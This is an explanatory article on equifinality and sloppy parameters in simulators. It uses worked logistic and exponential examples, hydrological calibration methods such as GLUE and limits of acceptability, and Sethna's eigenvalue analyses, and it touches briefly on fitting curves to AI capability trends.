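# Equifinality and sloppy parameters: when many settings of a simulator fit the past equally well

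## What does it mean that many parameter values fit the same data?

In computer modelling, equifinality means that many different versions of a model reproduce the observed data acceptably well. Hydrologists took up the term in the 1990s, when they found that very different settings of a model of rainfall and river flow could match the same records. In the early 2000s, physicists studying models of living cells described a related pattern they called sloppiness: a few combinations of a model's adjustable numbers control nearly all of its output, while other combinations can change enormously with little effect. Both findings matter for any forecast from a model fitted to past data. Such forecasts now include estimates of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance, and of whether AI systems that do AI research will speed up their own development.

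### The vocabulary of fitting

A simulator is a computer model that turns a set of numbers into a simulated history or future. A flood simulator, for instance, might take in rainfall and calculate the height of a river hour by hour. Its parameters are the numbers a user can adjust, such as how fast water drains through the soil, and a parameter set is a choice of values for all of them. Modellers can sometimes measure a parameter directly, but more often they have to calibrate, which means searching for values that make the simulator reproduce data they already have.

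Calibration needs a measure of fit, a single number for the distance between simulated and observed data. A common one, used in *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021), is the sum of the squared gaps between the two, with each gap first divided by the size of the measurement error at that data point. A small total means a close fit. The likelihood is the probability of obtaining the observed data if a given parameter set were correct and random error accounted for the remaining gaps. Many simulators contain no randomness themselves. The random part is the mismatch between the simulator's output and the data, as *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (Evangelou, Stankovic and colleagues, 2024) explains. When the errors follow a bell curve, the parameter set with the smallest sum of squares also has the highest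 likelihood.

A point calibration keeps only that one best parameter set, while Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over parameter values. They start with a prior, the distribution that reflects what people believed before they looked at the data, perhaps from physical reasoning or earlier studies. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior, the distribution after the data have come in. If two parameter sets have almost the same likelihood, the data barely change the odds between them, so the posterior odds are almost exactly the prior odds.

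### A worked example

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, with growth slowing as the quantity approaches a ceiling K. This is logistic growth, the usual S-shaped curve for populations, epidemics and the spread of new technologies. Its equation is

dy/dt = 0.5 · y · (1 − y/K), with the solution y(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−0.5t)).

The ceiling, K, appears only in the bracket of the equation. As long as y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is very close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential, whatever the value of K. The table compares growth with a ceiling of ten thousand, a ceiling of one million, and no ceiling.

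| Time | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.05 | 20.09 | 20.09 |
| 8 | 54.31 | 54.60 | 54.60 |
| 12 | 388 | 403 | 403 |
| 20 | 6,878 | 21,552 | 22,026 |
| 30 | 9,970 | 766,000 | 3,270,000 |

Suppose someone measures the quantity at times 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6, with an error of about 5% each time. At time 6 the predictions under the two ceilings differ by 0.2%, roughly a twenty-fifth of the measurement error, and at earlier times they differ by less. Even if every measurement fell exactly on the K = 1,000,000 curve, the likelihood of K = 10,000 would be only about 0.1% lower. Ordinary noise would shift the ratio of the two likelihoods by a few per cent in either direction, regardless of the true ceiling. Someone who initially gave each ceiling a 50% chance would typically end up between 49% and 51%. These figures assume that the growth rate is known exactly.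 If it isn't, raising the rate from 0.5 to about 0.5003 under the lower ceiling closes nearly all of the gap at time 6.

Whether this matters depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. At time 8, two steps past the data, the two curves still agree within about 0.5%, so the forecast is sound whichever ceiling is right. At time 30, one curve has flattened out near 9,970 and the other has reached about 766,000, a 77-fold difference. The early data determine the growth rate, which is enough to predict the near future, but they contain almost no information about the ceiling, which determines the distant future. A good fit to times 0 to 6 therefore supports the forecast for time 8 but not the one for time 30.

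Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem is general to S-shaped curves (sigmoids). Early observations carry plenty of information about growth but very little about what will eventually damp it. Past the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, new data pin down the ceiling but add little about the initial growth rate. Real forecasts have a poor record. People have fitted such curves to oil production since the 1950s and have repeatedly announced an imminent global peak while output kept rising. A paper of July 2020 forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that. They also describe a typical bias, in which a sigmoid fitted to partial data puts the inflection point close to the present.

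That bias is relevant to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which reanalyses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the time horizons of 15 leading models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. METR had fitted an exponential with a doubling time of seven months. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a sigmoid, which, unlike an exponential, eventually flattens out. They got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, less than six months before the newest model in the data. Their sigmoid has a much smaller squared error (27 against 340), but the comparison favours it because they chose it to minimise exactly that error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues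 accept that the data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Some trade-offs between parameters are exact. If a simulator's output depends only on the product of a and b, then 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 give identical results, and no measurement of that output, however precise, can separate them. This is called structural non-identifiability. *A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (2025) describes a cell population that grows through reproduction at rate a and migration at rate b, so that only the sum a + b affects its size. The growth rate of 0.5 in the example above could be 0.4 plus 0.1 or 0.1 plus 0.4, and nobody could tell which from the total count. Sometimes only a few values fit equally well, rather than an infinite range. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues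 (2025), in *Think before you fit*, mention the sum of two decaying exponentials, where swapping the two decay rates leaves the curve unchanged.

More data of the same kind cannot fix a structural problem, which, as *Model structures and structural identifiability* (2021) stresses, does not depend on the amount or quality of the data. Solving it requires observing something else (in the example, counting the arriving cells separately) or replacing the pair of parameters with a single one. Identifiability therefore depends on both the model and what is observed. *A mathematical theory and governed graph architecture* (2026) states as a theorem that reducing the observations can merge groups of indistinguishable parameter values but never split them.

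The logistic ceiling is different. The two values of K give different curves even at early times, and three noise-free points would determine the whole curve, but the early difference is too small to see through the noise in real measurements. This is practical non-identifiability, and in principle more data remove it. The amount needed depends heavily on when the measurements are taken. With 5% errors, and with the starting value and growth rate known exactly, it would take about 2,800 repeat measurements at time 6 to separate the two ceilings by two standard errors. One measurement at time 20 would be enough, because by then the curves differ by a factor of three.

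Evangelou and colleagues point out that "practical" identifiability has no agreed definition. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter practically identifiable when its confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data at a stated level, is finite. Preston and colleagues instead require the uncertainty to be acceptably low, which depends on what the modeller needs. For a forecaster, the width of the interval matters more than the label. Papers have labelled the logistic ceiling both ways. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) calls it non-identifiable from early data, while *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region from early and middle data but still counts the parameters as identifiable.

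A small change to the model can make the ceiling impossible to determine from early data, even in principle. Sandberg and colleagues consider a curve that follows a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that halfway mark would not determine the ceiling. Three perfect points would therefore fix K only if growth really is logistic, and there is no way to check that from early data.

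Sloppiness concerns how unevenly a model's output responds to its parameters. In the example with K = 10,000, raising the growth rate by 1% raises the value at time 6 by about 3%. Raising the ceiling by 1% raises it by about 0.002%, some 1,600 times less. The growth rate is a stiff direction and the ceiling a sloppy one. Two parameters show only the two extremes; in a sloppy model proper, with perhaps dozens of parameters, the sensitivities to different parameter combinations are spread roughly evenly over many powers of ten. (The formal test uses the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, a table of how strongly the data respond to each pair of parameters.)

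A sloppy model can still be identifiable, although people often use "sloppy" to mean "non-identifiable", and Evangelou and colleagues describe the two as equivalent in loose usage. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) examined six biological models that meet the usual criterion for sloppiness, the largest with 48 parameters. All six were structurally identifiable, at least locally, meaning that no nearby parameter set gives the same perfect data. They argue that such models can also be practically identifiable, given suitable experiments and moderate noise. A wide spread of sensitivities makes some directions in parameter space much harder to measure than others, but good enough data can still constrain the hard ones. Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016), in *The Geometry of Sloppiness*, show that any statement about sloppiness compares distances between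 outputs with distances between parameters, so it depends on how one chooses to measure distance between parameters, including the choice of units.

Analyses of identifiability and sloppiness usually assume that the model's equations are correct. Chis and colleagues state explicitly that they assume only the parameter values are uncertain and that a single true set exists. Preston and colleagues exclude errors in the model itself from their review, though they warn that such errors bias the estimates. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, uses the term "equifinality" without assuming that the equations are correct, and asks which models are acceptable given all the errors in the inputs, measurements and equations. Some of these errors are hard to express as noise. For example, a simulator may compute soil moisture as an average over several metres of ground while the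 instrument samples a few centimetres, so the two values would differ even if both were right.

Under this wider test, acceptable models need not share a structure. *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* (Freer and Beven, 2001) includes many model structures as well as many parameter sets within each one. The last column of the table shows a small example. Growth without a ceiling also gives 20.09 at time 6, but by time 30 it reaches 3.27 million, more than four times the higher of the two logistic forecasts. An analysis that only varied K between ten thousand and a million would have missed this model.

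Equifinality also does not require identical fits. One model may match the record visibly better than another, but both remain acceptable if the errors could explain the difference. Where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable models is partly a matter of judgement, and Beven concedes that there is no sharp boundary. The term is still used loosely. *A mathematical theory and governed graph architecture* calls equifinality the "empirical face" of structural identifiability. This is much narrower than Beven's meaning because it leaves out noisy data and wrong equations.

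A point calibration hides all four, because it returns one parameter set and one forecast whatever the cause of the ambiguity. Calibrating the logistic curve to times 0 to 6 this way would give a single ceiling, which would depend more on the noise, or on where the search happened to stop, than on the true ceiling. The fit would look just as close if the true ceiling were a hundred times higher.

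## What did hydrologists find when they looked for the best model of a river catchment?

A catchment is the land that drains to a single point on a river. Hydrologists who calibrated catchment models wanted the one parameter set that described each place best, but they kept finding many that did almost equally well. They called this "equifinality", a term older than their models. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy used it in his general systems theory for systems that reach the same end state from different starting points. Geomorphologists, who study landforms, used it for similar hills or valleys with quite different histories. A valley's shape alone may not be enough to tell which processes carved it.

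Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, brought the term "equifinality" into hydrology. Khatami, Peel and colleagues (2019), in *Equifinality and Flux Mapping*, trace its first use there to a work of his from 1975. Beven (1993) made it an argument about calibration in *Prophecy, reality and uncertainty in distributed hydrological modelling*, where he called the use of detailed catchment models "more an exercise in prophecy than prediction". In his 2006 manifesto, he set out the full thesis that modellers cannot single out one correct representation of a catchment given the usual limits on data, so they should consider all the acceptable ones when they judge how uncertain a prediction is.

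### Why a river record leaves parameters open

A rainfall-runoff model calculates a river's discharge, the volume of water passing a point each second, from rainfall and evaporation. SIMHYD, which Khatami and colleagues applied to Australian catchments, is a simple one with seven parameters and a daily time step. Rain first wets the leaves, and one parameter sets how much water they hold. The rest can reach the river by running off the surface when rain falls faster than the soil absorbs it, by moving through or over soil that is already wet, or by sinking to the groundwater and seeping out slowly as baseflow. A gauge at the outlet records only the total. If new parameter values send more water through the wet soil and less through the groundwater, the total may hardly change.

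Ten years of daily discharge make more than 3,600 values, but even these can fail to determine seven parameters, partly because each day's flow resembles the previous day's. Many catchments also respond to rain so simply that, as Beven points out, a linear formula often approximates the response surprisingly well. Many different models can reproduce a response that simple. Models also tend to gain parameters faster than data, because a hydrologist who wants to test an idea about some process has to add that process and its parameters to the model, and often nobody collects new measurements to set them.

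Beven (2002) argues in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment* that better physics does not solve this problem. Longer records and other kinds of data can help, but in practice they have not removed it. Greater realism can make it worse, because each added process needs parameters that nobody can estimate separately. Even a perfect model would need a vast number of local values, such as the soil properties at every point on a hillside.

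### The GLUE procedure

Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, proposed a method for working with many parameter sets at once, called generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE). It grew out of earlier work by George Hornberger, Robert Spear and Peter Young, who ran models with random parameter values and sorted the runs into "behavioural" ones, which reproduced the observed behaviour acceptably, and the rest. GLUE usually has six steps.

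1. Choose a feasible range for each parameter and draw values at random from those ranges, typically with every value equally likely, until there are thousands or millions of parameter sets.
2. Run the model with each set over a period that has observations.
3. Score each run against the observations.
4. Reject every set that scores below a chosen threshold. The survivors are the behavioural sets.
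5. Give each survivor a weight that rises with its score, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
6. Run all the survivors forward. At each time step, sort their predictions from lowest to highest, add up the weights in that order, and read off the values at which the running total reaches, say, 5% and 95%. These are the prediction bounds.

GLUE leaves the choice of score to the modeller. A common one is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency,

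NSE = 1 − Σ(Oₜ − Sₜ)² / Σ(Oₜ − Ō)²,

where Oₜ is the observed flow at time t, Sₜ the simulated flow, and Ō the average observed flow. A perfect simulation scores 1. A model that predicts the average flow every day scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Here is an invented example with five days of flow, in cubic metres per second. The observed flows average 5, and their squared distances from that average sum to 40. The threshold is 0.7, and each weight is proportional to the efficiency.

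| | Flow on days 1 to 5 | Sum of squared errors | NSE | Weight | Predicted peak of a larger flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2, 10, 6, 4, 3 | | | | |
| Set A | 2, 9, 7, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.352 | 31 |
| Set B | 2, 12, 6, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.333 | 44 |
| Set C | 3, 8, 6, 5, 3 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.315 | 25 |
| Set D | 4, 6, 6, 5, 4 | 22 | 0.45 | rejected | |

A point calibration would keep set A and forecast a peak of 31. GLUE gives a range of 25 to 44, with a weighted average of about 33. The three weights are nearly equal, so the scores barely favour one forecast over another. The threshold matters more, because raising it from 0.7 to 0.88 would exclude set C and raise the lower bound from 25 to 31.

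In one early study, Hornberger and colleagues had no sharp boundary to guide them, so they classed the top 30% of their runs as behavioural. Freer and Beven defend the procedure by arguing that it makes such choices explicit, so others can challenge them. Statisticians have objected that the weights are not true probabilities, and Beven accepts that the bounds are not guaranteed to contain a stated share of future observations. The bounds also rest on the assumption that parameter sets acceptable in the past will stay acceptable.

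### What the accepted sets look like

Beven and other GLUE users draw dotty plots to see how well a calibration has determined each parameter. Each dot shows one run, with the value of a single parameter on the horizontal axis and the run's score on the vertical axis. If the data determine the parameter, the highest-scoring dots cluster around one value. If high-scoring dots stretch across the plot, nearly any value of that parameter can give a good fit, provided the other parameters take suitable values.

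The manifesto's example comes from MAGIC, a model of how acid rain changes soil and stream water over decades. In *Investigating the uncertainty in predicting responses to atmospheric deposition*, Page, Beven and colleagues (2003) applied it to the Afon Gwy, a 3.88-square-kilometre catchment in Wales, for the years 1851 to 2041. They ran nine million random parameter sets and scored each by whether the simulated concentrations fell within acceptable limits at several dates. Only 5,700 passed, about one in 1,600. Yet they found that the sets that passed were spread widely across the ranges of most parameters.

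This strict test narrowed the individual parameters so little partly because the study varied 12 of them at once. If the test had cut every parameter's range by the same proportion, it would have had to keep about 54% of each range to leave one set in 1,600, because 0.54 multiplied by itself 12 times is roughly 1/1,600. Trade-offs between parameters, like the one between reproduction and migration in the cell population, can spread the surviving sets over even more of each range. The data can therefore contain information about a parameter even when its dotty plot is flat, because they may tightly constrain a combination that includes it.

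For the same reason, Beven warns that a set built from the most common accepted value of each parameter might fail the test. Hydrologists often take parameter values from studies of other places, but Beven sees no guarantee that values that worked separately elsewhere will work together at a new site.

Khatami and colleagues compared the paths water took to the river in their simulations, not just the parameter values. From 222 Australian catchments, they kept the 53 where SIMHYD fitted best, with an efficiency of at least 0.75, and ran a million random parameter sets for each. On the Bremer River in Queensland, the best efficiency they found was 0.78, and 3,644 sets came within 5% of it. In one of these sets, almost 95% of the river's water had travelled through or over wet soil. In another, almost 80% had come from groundwater. Both fitted the discharge record about equally well, so that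 record could not be used to choose between them.

Other catchments gave different results. At Dombakup Brook in Western Australia, 252 parameter sets came within 5% of the best fit, and in all of them groundwater supplied nearly all the flow. At Carmila Creek in Queensland, 287 sets came within 1% of the best fit, and their mixtures of the three routes covered about a quarter of all possible mixtures. Although the number of acceptable sets was similar, the record established where the water came from only at Dombakup Brook. So equifinality in the parameters does not always mean ambiguity about the process, and counting the acceptable sets cannot show whether it does.

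Khatami and colleagues cite a study by Nans Addor and Lieke Melsen, who found that the first author's institution clearly predicted which model a paper used, while the model's suitability for the research question played a less clear role.

### Was the search at fault?

Other hydrologists thought the search method was at fault. A conventional calibration program starts from one parameter set and makes small changes that improve the fit until no small change helps. It can stop at a local optimum, a set that fits better than its neighbours but worse than some distant set. Runs from different starting points may then return different sets, which looks like equifinality even if a single best set exists. Soroosh Sorooshian, Qingyun Duan and Vijai Gupta at the University of Arizona took this view. Their paper *Calibration of rainfall-runoff models* (1993) names the failure of conventional methods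 to find the global optimum as one major reason why calibration is hard.

To remedy this, *Effective and efficient global optimization for conceptual rainfall‐runoff models* (1992) introduced a better search algorithm called shuffled complex evolution. It improves several groups of parameter sets side by side and regularly shuffles members between groups, so that one group stuck at a local optimum does not end the search. The algorithm consistently found the global optimum of a test model called SIXPAR. Duan, Sorooshian and Gupta acknowledge in *Optimal use of the SCE-UA global optimization method for calibrating watershed models* that its success depends partly on its own settings.

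The algorithm removes one spurious source of disagreement between calibrations, but finding the best parameter set does not show how much better it fits than the others. Khatami and colleagues ran the same algorithm 20 times per catchment to establish the best achievable fit, and still found thousands of sets within 5% of it on the Bremer River. Equifinality can therefore remain even when the optimisation works well. Beven counts the Arizona group's 1992 results as independent evidence for equifinality, but the group rejected that reading and went on to look for models that were optimal in other senses. One was Pareto optimality, which means that no other set improves one measure of fit without worsening another.

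The two sides disagree about what a small difference in fit means. If the model's equations are right and the remaining gaps between model and data are random measurement noise, then over a long record even a slightly better fit is evidence for one parameter set over another, and the best-fitting set should be preferred. But if the gaps come largely from errors in the equations and the rainfall data, the best-fitting set may only be the one that best compensates for those errors.

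### Why Beven expects many acceptable models

At each time step, a hydrologist sees one number, the gap between simulated and observed flow. Errors in the rainfall data, the equations and the discharge measurement all contribute to it, and in a nonlinear model they interact. Rain gauges sample a few points in a catchment. Discharge is usually estimated too, since most stations measure the water level and convert it to flow with a curve that can be unreliable in large floods. Mismatches between modelled and measured quantities, such as soil moisture, also add to the gap.

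Calibration can hide these errors by letting one offset another. Beven gives the example of the first storms after a long dry spell, when models commonly predict too little flow. Raising the rainfall figures for those storms improves the fit but may leave the simulated soil too wet, which the calibration can offset by lowering the rainfall in later storms. The final fit looks good, but the corrections may have little to do with the real errors in the rain gauges. Mark Thyer and colleagues calibrated such corrections in 2009 and got rainfall multipliers from 0.5 to more than 3, a range that Beven considers physically unrealistic.

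The errors in rainfall and flow data differ from one period to the next, so the best parameter set differs too. Beven reports that this generally happens in optimisation studies, and that changing the measure of fit can also change which parameter set is best. On this argument, equifinality would remain even if hydrologists had the right equations, as long as the rainfall data they used as input and the flow data they tested against were imperfect.

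Data can also appear to confirm a model with the wrong structure. For years, soil scientists used an equation that predicted strongly binding pesticides would stay near the surface, and soil samples did show concentrations falling rapidly with depth. Then other researchers found pesticides in field drains, streams and deep groundwater. Beven explains that the equation assumed an average flow speed and left out the cracks and channels through which small amounts can move down quickly during storms. Adjusting the equation's parameters to fit the soil samples would not have revealed these pathways.

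Beven's argument against a single best model concerns simulation, where people use the model to represent how a catchment works. A flood forecaster who corrects the model with each new river reading mainly needs the next few hours to be right, and Beven agrees that an optimal forecast with an estimate of its uncertainty is enough for that.

### When every model can fail

Ranking parameter sets by an efficiency score always produces a best set, even when they all fit badly. Beven's manifesto proposed a stricter test, now known as limits of acceptability. The modeller first decides how far a simulation may differ from each observation, given the errors in the data. The modeller then rejects any parameter set that falls outside the limits for even one observation, and can't use a statistical error term to excuse the misfit. All the sets may fail, which Beven regards as the more instructive outcome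 because it points to a problem in the data or the equations.

The geophysicist Frank Press had applied a similar test to models of the Earth's interior in 1968. He generated five million models at random and checked whether each matched the planet's mass, its vibrations and the travel times of earthquake waves within set ranges. The standard model of the time failed the test, and six of the random models passed. Press discarded three of those six as physically implausible.

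A modeller can always widen the limits until some run passes. Gerrit van Straten and Karel Keesman did this openly with a model of algae in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. They had to widen the limits by 50% before the simplest version of the model produced any acceptable run. *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* therefore recommends setting the limits before running any simulations, based on an assessment of the errors in the data.

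In *UPH Problem 20*, Beven, Page and colleagues (2024) used past storms to set limits on the simulated flow of the River Kent, which drains 210 square kilometres of north-west England. For every storm on record, they calculated the runoff coefficient, the share of the rain that left as river flow. Some coefficients were above 1, so more water apparently left the catchment than fell on it. This is mostly due to bad data, since the Kent has no rain gauges on its higher ground. The researchers used the spread of coefficients among similar past storms to estimate how wrong the measurements for a given storm might be, and set the upper and lower limits on simulated flow accordingly.

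Hydrologists tested 100,000 random parameter sets of a model called Dynamic Topmodel. Some had efficiencies above 0.9, but every one of them fell outside the limits at some time step. The researchers then relaxed the test to suit their purpose of predicting flood peaks. They compared flows in order of size, allowed timing errors of up to two hours, and let a set fall outside the limits in up to 5% of time steps. For flows above 10 cubic metres per second, 2,064 sets passed.

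None of the sets with the highest efficiencies was among the 2,064 survivors, because some of the best scorers simulated the peaks poorly. Weighting parameter sets by efficiency would have given the most influence to sets that fail the test relevant to floods. The survivors should also be treated with some caution, since they passed a looser test, used only after no set had passed the strict one. In an earlier analysis of the same runs, though, the sets that passed a test on the 26 largest peaks gave a range of predictions that included the highest peaks of the 2005 and 2009 floods, which were not used to select them.

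*A short history of philosophies of hydrological model evaluation and hypothesis testing* (Beven, 2025) reviews nine approaches to judging models since the 1960s. The newest challenge to equifinality comes from deep learning, in which a neural network learns to predict river flow directly from data, often more accurately than conventional models. Someone suggested to Beven that an optimised network solves the equifinality problem. Beven doubts this in *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences* (2026), because a network has far more adjustable numbers than a conventional model and learns from the same flawed records. Other sets of those numbers might fit almost as well as the chosen one, though Beven knew of no study that had tested this conjecture.

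Beven accepts that how a neural network gets its answers hardly matters for short-term flood forecasts, but thinks it does matter when the rainfall or the catchment changes, because the river may then behave in ways that the training data do not cover. He recalls that hydrologists once defended detailed physical models as a way to predict the effects of such changes. They expected the parameters to be easy to adjust for a changed catchment, but the parameters turned out to be too hard to estimate with any certainty.

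## What makes a model sloppy, and why are so many models like this?

A dotty plot shows how far one parameter can vary, but not which combinations of parameters the data have fixed. In the early 2000s James Sethna, a physicist at Cornell University, and several colleagues calculated those combinations for a 48-parameter model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. A few combinations strongly affected the model's output, and the effects of the rest declined through many powers of ten with no obvious gap. The group called this pattern sloppy, found it in many other models, and tried to explain it.

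### From the cost function to an ellipsoid

The analysis starts with a cost function, which is half the usual sum of squares:

C(θ) = ½ Σᵢ [(yᵢ(θ) − dᵢ) / σᵢ]²

Here θ is a parameter set, yᵢ a simulated value, dᵢ the matching observation and σᵢ the size of its measurement error. At the best fit the slope of C is zero in every direction, so what matters is its curvature, meaning how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away. The Hessian is the table of these curvatures, with one entry for each pair of parameters:

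Hⱼₖ = ∂²C / ∂(log θⱼ) ∂(log θₖ)

With logarithms, the entries describe relative changes, since a step of 0.01 in the natural logarithm is a change of about 1%. This helps when comparing parameters with different units, such as a concentration and a rate.

If the model fits the data perfectly at the best parameter set, the Hessian simplifies to

Hⱼₖ = Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²) · ∂yᵢ/∂(log θⱼ) · ∂yᵢ/∂(log θₖ).

A diagonal entry in this table measures how strongly one parameter affects the output. An off-diagonal entry is large when two parameters affect the output in similar ways. When the errors follow a bell curve, the table is the Fisher information matrix, as Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*.

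Near the best fit, parameter sets that fit the data equally well lie on an ellipse if there are two parameters, and on an ellipsoid if there are more. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which are particular combinations of parameters. The length of each axis is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue for that combination, so the axes are short in stiff directions, where λ is large, and long in sloppy ones, where λ is small. If the largest eigenvalue is a million times the smallest, the longest axis is a thousand times the shortest.

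### Two decaying exponentials

Suppose a detector records the total radiation from two substances that decay at rates a and b:

y(t) = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

The true rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2, and the detector observes the total at all times with the same error, which we can set to 1. The sum in the Hessian then becomes an integral over time. A small increase in log a changes the output by −a·t·e^(−at) per unit, and likewise for b, so the entries are

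- H_aa = 1/(4a) = 0.25
- H_bb = 1/(4b) = 0.208
- H_ab = 2ab/(a + b)³ = 0.225

The off-diagonal entry is nearly as large as the two diagonal entries because the two rates have almost the same effect on the total. The eigenvalues are about 0.456 and 0.0028, a ratio of about 160, so the long axis of the ellipse is about 13 times the short one. Both rates rise or fall together along the short axis, while along the long axis one rises as the other falls by a similar percentage. The table shows how the two directions differ.

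| Time | a = 1, b = 1.2 | Both rates 10% higher | a 10% higher, b 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.094 | 1.160 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.600 | 0.672 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.182 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.026 |

At time 1, raising both rates changes the total by 0.069. Moving them by the same amounts in opposite directions changes it by 0.003, about a twentieth as much. So the data constrain the average rate well but the difference between the rates poorly.

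The example also shows why varying one parameter at a time can mislead. With b held at 1.2, the data allow only a narrow range for a. If b can change to compensate, that range is more than six times as wide.

The problem gets sloppier as the rates get closer. With b = 10, the long axis is about three times as long as the short one, and with b = 1.02 it is more than a hundred times as long. Extra terms also make it sloppier. Adding a third substance with a rate of 1.44 raises the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 160 to about 11,000.

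However, an ellipse describes only small changes. Further along the long axis, the two rates become equal at about 1.1 and then swap values, and a = 1.2 with b = 1 fits perfectly again. This second solution can't be detected from the Hessian at the first.

### Seventeen models of living cells

Sethna's group then tested whether their growth-factor model was unusual. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) analysed it and 16 other published models, mostly from an online database. The models described processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism, and had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters.

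They took the published parameter values as true and used the model, rather than real measurements, to generate complete time courses for every type of molecule in it. They then calculated how quickly those curves changed as the parameters varied. Missing data therefore could not explain their results.

In all but one of the 17 models, the eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of a million. They were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so no clear cut-off separated the parameter combinations that mattered from the rest. Some later descriptions get this wrong. For example, *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) defines sloppiness by a clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the survey.

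The axes of the ellipsoids also rarely lined up with single parameters, and even the stiffest combinations often involved many parameters. A modeller therefore could not simply sort the parameters into important and unimportant ones and drop the unimportant ones.

In their survey, Gutenkunst and colleagues also estimated how well an ideal experiment would determine the parameters. They assumed 100 data points per parameter, each with an error of 10%, and a model that was exactly right. The growth-factor model would need 4,800 data points under this assumption, whereas the real study had 68. In most of the 17 models, many parameters still had an uncertainty above 100%, meaning that the upper end of the 95% range was more than twice the lower end. These figures come from the ellipsoid approximation, which becomes unreliable when the ranges are very wide, but they suggest that a shortage of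 data is not the only cause of the problem.

### Parameters with similar effects

Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006), in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, traced sloppiness to redundancy. In many models, several parameters affect the output in nearly the same way, so a change in one can make up for a change in another. They extended the radiation example to twelve common radioactive substances. Even with perfect equations, parameter values and data, each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was ten billion times smaller than the largest.

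They also offered an argument for why the eigenvalues should fall by a roughly constant factor. It applies to an idealised model in which swapping any two parameters leaves the output unchanged and all the parameters lie within a small distance ε of a common value.

1. Write each parameter as the common value plus a small deviation. Because swapping parameters makes no difference, the output can depend only on totals over all of them: the sum of the deviations, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes, and so on.
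2. Moving one parameter changes the sum of the deviations at full strength. It changes the sum of squares by an amount proportional to ε, and the sum of cubes by an amount proportional to ε².
3. Some combinations of changes leave the first sum alone, such as raising one parameter and lowering another. Their effect on the output is weaker by a factor of about ε. Combinations that leave the first two sums alone are weaker by about ε², and the pattern continues.
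4. Eigenvalues measure squared effects, so they shrink in the sequence 1, ε², ε⁴, ε⁶.

The powers of the deviations in step 2 form a Vandermonde matrix. The two-exponential model fits the argument well. The logarithms of its two rates lie about 0.09 on either side of their midpoint, so ε² is about 0.008, and the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.006 times the larger.

Waterfall and colleagues had to assume a general statement about the eigenvalues of such matrices, which they had checked numerically but not proved. Quinn, Wilber and colleagues (2018) proved it in *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models*. Real models also do not meet the conditions, which is a larger difficulty. The parameters of a cell model are not interchangeable, and their values can differ by many powers of ten. Waterfall and colleagues suggested that real models contain groups of nearly interchangeable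 parameters, each with its own regular sequence of eigenvalues, and that the full spectrum mixes these sequences. They showed this for the radiation model with both the starting amounts and the rates unknown, but it remained a conjecture for cell models.

### The model manifold

A second explanation applies even when no parameters are interchangeable. *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2009) treats each simulated data point as a coordinate. Evaluating the two-exponential model at three times gives three numbers for each choice of a and b, and these numbers locate a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all possible choices form a curved surface called the model manifold. It has edges where a rate is zero or infinite and where the two rates are equal. Fitting the model means finding the point on the surface closest to the observed data.

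A model with more parameters and more data has a surface with more dimensions, and the surface is usually far wider in some directions than in others. A ribbon has the same kind of shape, since it is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares*, Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2010) called the many-dimensional version a hyper-ribbon. In an eight-parameter example from their earlier paper, the surface was about 10,000 times wider in its widest direction than in its narrowest.

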